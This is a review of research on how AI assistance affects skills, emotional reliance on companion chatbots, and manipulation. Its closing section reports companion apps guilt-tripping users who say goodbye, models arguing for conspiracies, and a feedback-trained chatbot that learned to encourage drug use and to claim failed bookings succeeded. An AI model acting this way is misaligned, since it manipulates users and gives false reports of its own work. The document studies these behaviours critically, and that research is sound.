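Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of their control group. In their first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings. Other online experiments that rely on asking people not to use AI, including the one by Liu and colleagues, could have the same problem.

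In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request simulated AI help. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

These experiments are all short because researchers can't easily watch people learn for years. Records of real work can cover years, but they don't reliably show skill. Two programmers using AI can submit equally good code, with nothing in it to show that one has practised and the other has let AI replace practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) compared the 2018 to 2025 records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, with entry to contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with the supervised qualifying rounds admitting programmers who have practised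 and keeping out those who have let AI replace practice, though the study is observational.

Data on AI use at work show people applying skills they already have, while the experiments that measure learning are too small to represent a workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the "stock–formation gap" and states that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

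### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that AI can damage an existing skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. During a colonoscopy they look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

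Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

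The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so the widely quoted "6%" is a fall of six percentage points. The relative fall is about 21%, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the same figure. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be quite small or considerably larger than six points.

Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause. The paper suggests that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. It cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was also looking for polyps. If so, the doctors might still have had the skill but paid less attention when the AI was off.

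But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, and unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway.

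A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This time the researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the two periods without AI.

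Pedersen and colleagues propose that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much, since it did not raise their detection rate even with it on. If so, they are a poor test of what happens to doctors who depend on it. Some of the less experienced doctors, who did benefit from the AI, performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill among them.

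A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline, but it ran for three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. That study justifies a proper trial, but it is too weak to establish that months of AI assistance make experienced doctors worse.

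### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias can occur without a loss of skill. A programmer may know how to spot a security flaw and still accept flawed code from an assistant because it looks finished and the deadline is close. Ibrahim and colleagues point to several features of language models that make this more likely, including confident phrasing, citations that give an impression of expertise, and a tendency to agree with what the user already believes. Models can also present invented facts in the same tone as true ones.

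The same researchers used three language models to search 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people relied on AI without adequate checking. Such cases increased between 2015 and 2025, along with AI incident reports in general. This shows that the problem has persisted, but researchers can't calculate the rate of automation bias from a database of failures because it doesn't show how often people catch mistakes.

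People also rely too little on AI, as many participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial did. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced endoscopists may have disliked the AI too much to use it well, and a few found its sound alerts particularly disturbing.

Skill loss would make automation bias more harmful. Someone who never learned to debug is unlikely to catch a bad suggestion, however carefully they look. This is a particular concern for people whose job is to oversee AI.

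### When AI helps people learn

Several trials have found that AI improves learning. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 maths classes to eight weeks of either normal lessons or lessons that used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, about half the time. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. Classes with the chatbot gained 0.26 standard deviations more, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

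The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, and Google was testing its own product. The benefit was about 0.2 larger for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's starting score, which implies that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained very little.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite in their fractions experiments, where people who had used AI did worse when they later worked without it. One difference is that teachers in Sierra Leone directed how pupils used the AI. They set the goals for each lesson, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs to work with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Pupils were looking for a direct answer in only 5% of conversations, and 2% of Gemini's messages gave a solution outright. By contrast, most people in the AI group of the second fractions experiment said they had used the assistant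 mainly to get answers. Giving people access to an assistant doesn't determine whether they will use it to learn or to finish sooner.

The studies also differed in what learners had without AI. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a chatbot may have supplied explanations that pupils would otherwise have gone without. The control group in the fractions experiments saw the correct solution after every wrong answer, so they could learn from practising alone. Pupils in Sierra Leone took their tests after weeks of lessons, while participants in the fractions experiments began theirs as soon as they lost access to the assistant. With so many differences, it isn't possible to say which one explains the opposite results.

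AI has helped older learners too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams where students could not use AI. In *StudentBench* (2026), which had 2,383 participants, an hour of AI tutoring for the GRE (a US graduate admissions test) improved scores about as much as an hour with a human tutor.

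Bastani and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that design matters, because they compared two kinds of help in the same setting. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version that guided them through the work partly reduced the harm. Together with the findings on programmers and on users who asked for hints, this makes it likely that AI harms learning most when it does the thinking a task was meant to exercise. Products that make users think could therefore help, provided that people don't switch to one that gives them the answer.

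### The calculator objection

One could argue that losing a skill does no harm if a reliable tool can replace it, and that it frees time for something better. Few adults regret being slow at long division, for example. Ibrahim and colleagues largely accept this argument for mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm.

They give two reasons why language models are different. First, models are not yet reliably correct across everything people use them for, so users still need enough skill to catch mistakes. Second, the abilities at risk (reasoning, writing, judgement and dealing with emotions) are broad and support one another. A person who gets worse at critical thinking may get worse at evaluating any information, including the model's output.

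The argument from reliability will weaken as models improve, and it hardly applies to the fractions experiments, where the assistant had the correct solutions from the start. For those experiments, a better reply to the calculator objection is Liu and colleagues' point that children need fractions to learn algebra. An adult who forgets how to divide fractions has already had that benefit, but a child who never learns may be unable to follow later maths. The objection is therefore much stronger for adults who already have a skill than for children still learning it.

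The claim about connected abilities is plausible, but none of the experiments here tested whether getting worse at one task made people worse at another. They measured how well people worked with fractions, answered reading questions, used one programming library and found polyps. Reduced persistence would be the most worrying sign of a broad effect, since people need persistence to learn almost anything. So far, the evidence for it is that people skipped a few questions on the same kind of task minutes after losing the AI.

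The objection also assumes that people with the tool do at least as well as they did before they had it. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and afterwards in 25.3% with it on and 22.4% with it off. Changes in the patients could explain the drop from 28.4% to 25.3%, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Still, the claim that the tool makes up for the lost skill needs evidence that these figures don't provide.

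Even within one job, some skills are safer to lose than others. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because they expected remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. A programmer can probably forget Trio's commands without much harm, but losing the ability to tell why a program is failing would be more serious, because programmers use that ability to find the AI's mistakes.

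## When does emotional reliance on AI become harmful?

Researchers can test for a lost skill by taking the AI away and giving the person a task. Emotional reliance is harder to judge, because there is no correct amount of comfort, and someone who talks to a chatbot when upset may be better off for it. The best-supported concern so far is that AI replaces contact with other people. The strongest experiment found only a small effect, among people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company.

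### How attachment forms

People readily see minds in very simple things. In a classic experiment, viewers watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described them as chasing, fighting and escaping. Conversation is a much stronger cue, since until recently only a person could keep up a varied one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this effect, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Coherent, responsive or emotional wording makes it seem that somebody is behind the words, and this impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer.

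Designers can strengthen the impression with a name, a voice or a habit of writing "I feel". A companion app also replies at any hour, without the tiredness or bad moods that affect people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Replika users said in interviews that the chatbot seemed non-judgemental and that this let them open up without social risk. Such self-disclosure is one of the main ways people become close to each other. A system that stores details from earlier chats can also ask how an apology went after last night's argument, which makes separate conversations start to feel like a relationship.

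Many people who form emotional bonds with chatbots were not looking for them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Some of them may have been describing a role in a story. But a later study by much the same team, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found that people who used the chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later and shared more about themselves with the chatbots.

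### Where comfort turns into over-reliance

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support and help managing feelings. They call it over-reliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy.

A student who talks to an AI companion for an hour about a difficult roommate, calms down and then speaks to the roommate is getting ordinary comfort. The use would be compulsive if the student had tried several times to stop and couldn't, and exclusive if the student no longer told friends about anything that mattered. If the student left the decision about whether to forgive the roommate to the companion, the student would have given up some autonomy. The student talks for an hour in every case, so time spent is a poor guide to whether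 the reliance is harmful.

With factual advice, over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this definition has no equivalent for emotional support, and that a threshold based on intensity would require somebody to decide how much support is too much. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated model responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. They agreed in only 71–77% of cases on whether a response was desirable.

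### Fourteen behaviours and 35 harms

OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment to the model "at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations, so its definition already includes harm. The taxonomy by Nguyen and colleagues separates behaviours from harms. Its first part lists 14 behaviours that a reader can observe in a transcript, and its second lists 35 harms. Of these harms, 20 affect the individual (such as sadness or lost confidence), ten affect a particular relationship with the AI or another person, and five affect wider social life (such as isolation or divorce).

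They applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, having first removed 41 that were purely role-play. Three to five people coded each conversation and kept the labels that a majority supported. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 conversations, or 63%:

| Behaviour | Conversations (out of 72) |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
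| Sharing details of one's private life | 35 |
| Trusting its advice on personal matters | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort or closeness | 16 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or make important personal decisions | 13 |
| Picking up emotions from it | 9 |
| Distress when it departs from its expected role | 8 |
| Hurt or anger after a conflict with it | 6 |
| Describing it as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 |
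| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 4 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 3 |
| Fear or grief about losing it | 2 |
| Returning compulsively after trying to stop | 1 |

The 63% is not a rate of over-reliance, because the most common behaviours are things people do with any confidant. The behaviours closest to what people usually mean by over-reliance, such as withdrawing from other people or being unable to stop, were among the rarest. Transcripts are a poor way to detect these rarer behaviours, though, because someone who keeps returning against their own wishes may never mention it. The behaviours as a whole were also very concentrated, with five conversations containing 61% of the messages that showed any of them.

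Harms appeared in 12 conversations, so at least 60 of the 72 with a reliance behaviour contained no visible harm. This is one reason Nguyen and colleagues refuse to infer harm from reliance. Harm can also occur without over-reliance, as when a single cruel reply upsets somebody who hardly uses the app. There is also an ethical reason to avoid the inference, since calling a close bond with an AI a dysfunction imposes someone else's view of how to seek comfort on people with few other sources of support.

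The coders recorded a harm only when they had evidence linking it to the AI. They counted sadness caused by a companion seeming to lose interest, but not sadness about a divorce that a user mentioned to the chatbot. One woman apologised to her companion and felt guilty for not having made more time for it, a fairly clear case of harm arising from reliance. Other harms look more like the result of a bad reply. A man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking for his name. A woman who could not afford a therapist felt worse after a chatbot encouraged her to see one.

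The lists of harms and behaviours both include dependence. "Dependency" is one of the 35 harms and accounts for 19 of the 117 instances of harm, while emotional dependence on the AI is one of the 14 behaviours. Some of the overlap that Nguyen and colleagues report between reliance and harm therefore follows from the definitions. The principle is still a good one, and it matters for any company that wants to act on such signals. Going by these transcripts, a company that interrupted users for calling a chatbot their friend would usually be interrupting people who had come to no visible harm.

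### Companion use and well-being

Transcripts leave out most of a person's life, so other researchers have surveyed users about their well-being. Zhang and colleagues' survey, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, measured it with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users who were similar in age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use (β = −0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25). The association was also negative when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions or from chat histories that 237 of them donated.

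However, intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. This may be because cheerful people are more enthusiastic about chatbots, as the measure of intensity included pride in using them as well as frequency of use. The association disappeared in the sample with chat histories.

Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more had lower well-being. This is surprising because confiding in people tends to help. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers suspect several reasons, including that a chatbot cannot confide in return, may respond badly to emotionally loaded messages, and is designed to keep the conversation going. Existing distress may also explain the result, since 61% of high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state would have scored low on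 well-being even if they had not told a chatbot about it. The researchers could test the disclosure result on two measures of companionship, and it held for only one.

The survey also tested whether chatbots compensate for a lack of friends. People with fewer close ties were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and had lower well-being, but companionship use did not detectably narrow the well-being gap between them and people with more ties.

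A single survey can't separate cause from effect, so in the later study Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the second survey. But people who were still heavily engaged at that point had lower well-being, and this link was explained mainly by time spent with other people. Those who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with others in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and those who spent less time with others felt worse.

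The indirect effect through the whole chain is weak, at about −0.02. The year between surveys gives only limited evidence of what caused what, because Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with people and current well-being in the same second survey. Someone who became depressed that spring might have stopped going out and then turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and those who came back had started with lower well-being than those who did not. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't remove every difference.

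### Two weeks without AI

Experiments avoid some of these problems. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation even though it comes from a randomized trial. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was worse than not using one.

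A parallel OpenAI study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon and concentrated among a small number of users.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and removed access to AI from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The control group gave up AI for one day so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study.

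Loneliness fell more in the group that went without AI for two weeks (β = −0.10 standard deviations, p = 0.03), but the effect was half the size of what researchers conventionally call small. Two weeks after people resumed using AI, the difference was −0.16. This doesn't necessarily mean the effect grew, because only 442 people answered the later survey and the researchers used a different statistical model for it.

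About 84% of these users said that productivity was their most frequent use of ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Emotional reliance therefore probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces human contact even when people don't use it for company. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother, or brainstorm with it instead of with a colleague.

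Several results fit this explanation. The group without AI reported more in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and more social support (β = 0.10), and they did not work less. The gap between the groups in daily time spent socialising also widened over the fortnight. But when the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of responses mentioned turning to people for help or contact that participants would otherwise have sought from AI, while 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions from devices, and 42% reported little or no change. Part of the benefit may come from using screens less, as it seems to in similar experiments with social media.

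The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. In the two-week group, 86% completed the intervention's final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, so the people left in each group may have differed. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 or more. In a study that size, a smaller effect tends to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated it, though repeated surveys improved the study's precision. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, which is surprising if AI use is replacing time with other people. People with older accounts did benefit more.

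Giving up AI had no significant effect on participants' mood or their wider psychological well-being. The experiment excluded anyone unwilling to stop for $40 a week, which probably ruled out the people who were most attached. It is good evidence that ordinary use can make people slightly lonelier, but it can't show what would happen to someone who depends on an AI companion every night.

### Do lonely people use AI more, or does AI make people lonelier?

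*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, published in *Psychological Science*. Loneliness appeared to lead people to chatbots for companionship, and that use appeared to leave them lonelier over time. If so, a person could get caught in a loop where loneliness leads to more time with the chatbot, which leaves fewer chances to meet people.

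Other research, however, suggests that chatbots can benefit users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2026 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, is one example, and some users credit companions with easing suicidal thoughts. Chatbots built specifically for psychological support have also produced good results. Still other studies have found very little effect. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier studies about as long as theirs also found limited evidence of any change in psychological well-being.

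These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Someone alone one evening may well feel less lonely after half an hour with an AI companion than after half an hour with nothing to do, but could still be seeing friends less often by the end of the year. A short experiment can detect the first effect, while detecting the second takes months and a measure of the person's social life. Few studies have had both, and none of those described here randomly assigned people to use a companion for a year.

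Effects probably also differ between people. Based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, for better or worse. The interviews can't establish this, but if it is true, a trial would need enough participants to study the people whom AI companions help separately from those they harm.

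### Grief when a companion changes

Even someone who has been content with an AI companion for years can lose it overnight, because the company that runs it can change or withdraw it. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, including for adults outside Italy. Some users experienced this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

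De Freitas and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT one. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika community and 15% in the ChatGPT one also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

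The timing makes it fairly clear that the updates caused the reaction, but it is much less clear how many users grieved. The figures are shares of posts, not of users, and unhappy people post more after a change they dislike. Reddit also attracts the most enthusiastic users, and a phrase in a post isn't enough for a diagnosis. The larger shift among Replika users may reflect closer relationships, but Replika also gave no warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance.

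De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. The danger is that it leaves them exposed to a company's decisions. Reliance can therefore be harmful without being excessive. A widower who talks to an AI companion for twenty minutes a day, and sees his friends as often as ever, could be badly hurt when it stops recognising him. Some companies also press users to stay when they try to leave, a harm closer to manipulation than to grief.

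### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Researchers often describe heavy reliance on chatbots as "attachment" or "addiction". Both words have stricter meanings than the evidence described here can support.

In psychology, attachment is a specific pattern of behaviour. A child attached to a parent seeks them out when frightened, explores more confidently when they are near, and protests when they leave. Some AI users clearly seek out a chatbot when frightened, and the reaction to the Replika update resembles a child's protest at separation. But a Reddit post about feeling bereft only records what one person wrote when upset. To establish attachment, researchers would need to observe all of these behaviours in the same people over time.

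The evidence for addiction has a similar gap. Neuroscience News reports that researchers compared 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots, or worried that they might be, with six standard components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found people who could not stop thinking about a chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, and saw their work, studies or relationships suffer. But every post came from someone who already suspected an addiction, so the analysis cannot show that chatbot addiction is a separate disorder.

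The posts also fell into three patterns: role-play and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and prolonged question-and-answer sessions. Someone who can't stop asking factual questions may have little in common with someone who is in love with a chatbot. AI addiction is not currently a clinical diagnosis, and to establish it as a distinct addiction, researchers would have to show what these patterns share and that depression, loneliness or another compulsive habit does not explain them better.

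The label may matter less to the person than the consequences. A student who fails a term after spending every night in a chatbot role-play has been harmed, whatever clinicians call it. The label matters more for treatment, because cutting down should help if the chatbot is the problem. But if the person is using it to cope with depression, taking it away could leave the depression untreated and remove a source of comfort.

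### How many people are affected?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people active on ChatGPT in a given week show certain signs of trouble. The table applies its percentages to 700 million weekly users, a round figure for ChatGPT's audience in mid-2025:

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 700 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |
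| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |

The figures are easy to confuse, particularly because 0.15% appears twice for different things. Around half a million people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, not a million. Adding the rows would count some users more than once, since some show more than one sign.

All three are rough estimates. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when cases are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose 350,000 users were over-attached, and a detector caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users. The false alarms, about 700,000 of them, would bring the total to 1.05 million, three times the true number. Any real cases the detector missed would lower the estimate.

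The percentages also don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems. People with psychosis use chatbots too, although a chatbot that agrees with a delusion can reinforce it. And a weekly figure can't show whether the same million people struggle every week or different people struggle for a short time.

Emotional use is far more common than these signs. Recent US surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. A poll cited by Boles, which also counted uses such as relationship advice, put personal use at 27%. Most of these people, and most participants in the deactivation experiment, would not appear in OpenAI's count of heightened attachment. Someone who has stopped asking friends for help because ChatGPT is quicker may show no sign of attachment to it.

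## What separates AI manipulation from persuasion?

When someone types "goodbye" to an AI companion, the app might answer, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports similar replies in popular apps and an experiment that tested this one on people trying to end a conversation. It looks like a clear case of manipulation, though friends also ask each other to stay, and few people would object to that.

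Persuasion is easier to define than manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes it as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation changes what people believe or do in some other way, and accounts differ on which ways count.

### Three accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This fits a user who feels guilty and stays without thinking about it. It fits less well if the user stays because they believe the message "I need you", since they have reasoned sensibly from a false premise. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases. It defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information,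 so deception is one form of it.

On another account, manipulation exploits a weakness. The plea relies on courtesy, which is hardly a weakness between people but becomes one if software can trigger it at will by claiming a need it doesn't have. This helps explain why the message may be riskier for a lonely user than for someone with plans to see friends. But the account is too broad on its own, because it also covers a teacher who opens a lesson with a cliffhanger, which exploits a quirk of attention without wronging anyone.

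A third possibility is that manipulation is hidden influence. On a strict reading, the plea wouldn't count, because it is not hidden. But the user may not see the commercial interest behind it. Most companion apps earn money from adverts, subscriptions or add-ons, so they benefit when people stay longer. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, imagines a case that depends more on concealment. Augmented-reality glasses show a sports fan a passer-by whose team jersey advertises a nearby bar, and other people on the street may not see the same thing. The fan mistakes the advert for a stranger and so can't discount it. The case is hypothetical, but it suggests that hiding an influence can make manipulation worse, even if manipulation doesn't require concealment.

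Michael Klenk, a philosopher whom Akbulut and colleagues cite, makes a similar point in a paper title that calls online manipulation "sometimes hidden, always careless". If carelessness means pursuing an effect without regard for whether the person has good reason to go along, the goodbye message is careless. A message that nobody planned would be too, which matters when a model picks up the behaviour in training.

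### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm someone. Process harm occurs whenever somebody tries to subvert a person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for the person.

Suppose the user was about to drive home drunk, and the plea stopped them. The outcome is good, but the app achieved it by exploiting their guilt with a falsehood. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "pro tanto" harmful, meaning that the harm always counts against it, but other considerations can outweigh that harm. Most people would probably accept manipulation to prevent a crash, but they would be less likely to accept it to keep a user chatting for another ten minutes.

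If a user laughs at a manipulative message and closes the app, there is no bad outcome, so "wronged" is perhaps a better word than "harmed". Developers still have a practical reason to count failed attempts, because before release they can observe what a model writes much more easily than how it will affect users' lives. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, by contrast, applies only where the AI causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

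A bad outcome is not enough to show manipulation, because honest persuasion can also end badly. Someone may invest in a fund after hearing an accurate and balanced case for it, and then lose the money.

### When a companion won't say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps, after short chats in which GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to 37.4% of these goodbyes on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

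The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read similar exchanges from a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
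|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five of the companion's manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did, but the needy plea was the least effective, adding only about 26 seconds. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger helped explain why people sent more messages. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

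The participants had used the companion for 15 minutes. Guilt might work much better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year, but the experiment did not test this.

When a user says goodbye, "One more thing" is the companion's hardest reply to classify. If the companion has something useful to add, the reply is ordinary conversation, but if it invents something to hold the user's attention, it misleads the user about the reason to stay. People rated this reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them want to abandon the app. A company that selected replies by how long users stayed and how few abandoned the app would probably choose this one, so user complaints are a poor guide to which tactics work.

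### Outsiders, companies and training

A third party can use an AI model to manipulate other people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward. Later corrections reversed the effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

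A company can also design its own product to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues suspect this explains the farewell messages. Flourish, which sells no premium add-ons and focuses on well-being, fits their explanation, but one contrasting app is weak evidence. The audit also can't show that anyone at the other companies wrote or chose the messages. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character whose creator wrote him as a jealous boyfriend might object to a goodbye whatever the company intended.

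There may also be no such intention anywhere, because a model can learn to manipulate people from the feedback they give it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users. In one of their settings, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. The training worked as a loop:

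1. The chatbot, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct that already had safety training, replied to a large number of invented users.
2. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers had set it up so that these users liked hearing encouragement to give in.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made the chatbot more likely to produce replies like the best-rated ones, and less likely to produce replies like the worst-rated.
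4. The updated chatbot talked to users again, and the cycle repeated.

A chatbot learned to manipulate users without being told to. Its replies varied at random, and the slightly more encouraging ones earned better ratings, so each version encouraged users a little more than the last. Within a few rounds it was supporting drug use and violence. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to say it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users could not see the error and reacted badly when told about it.

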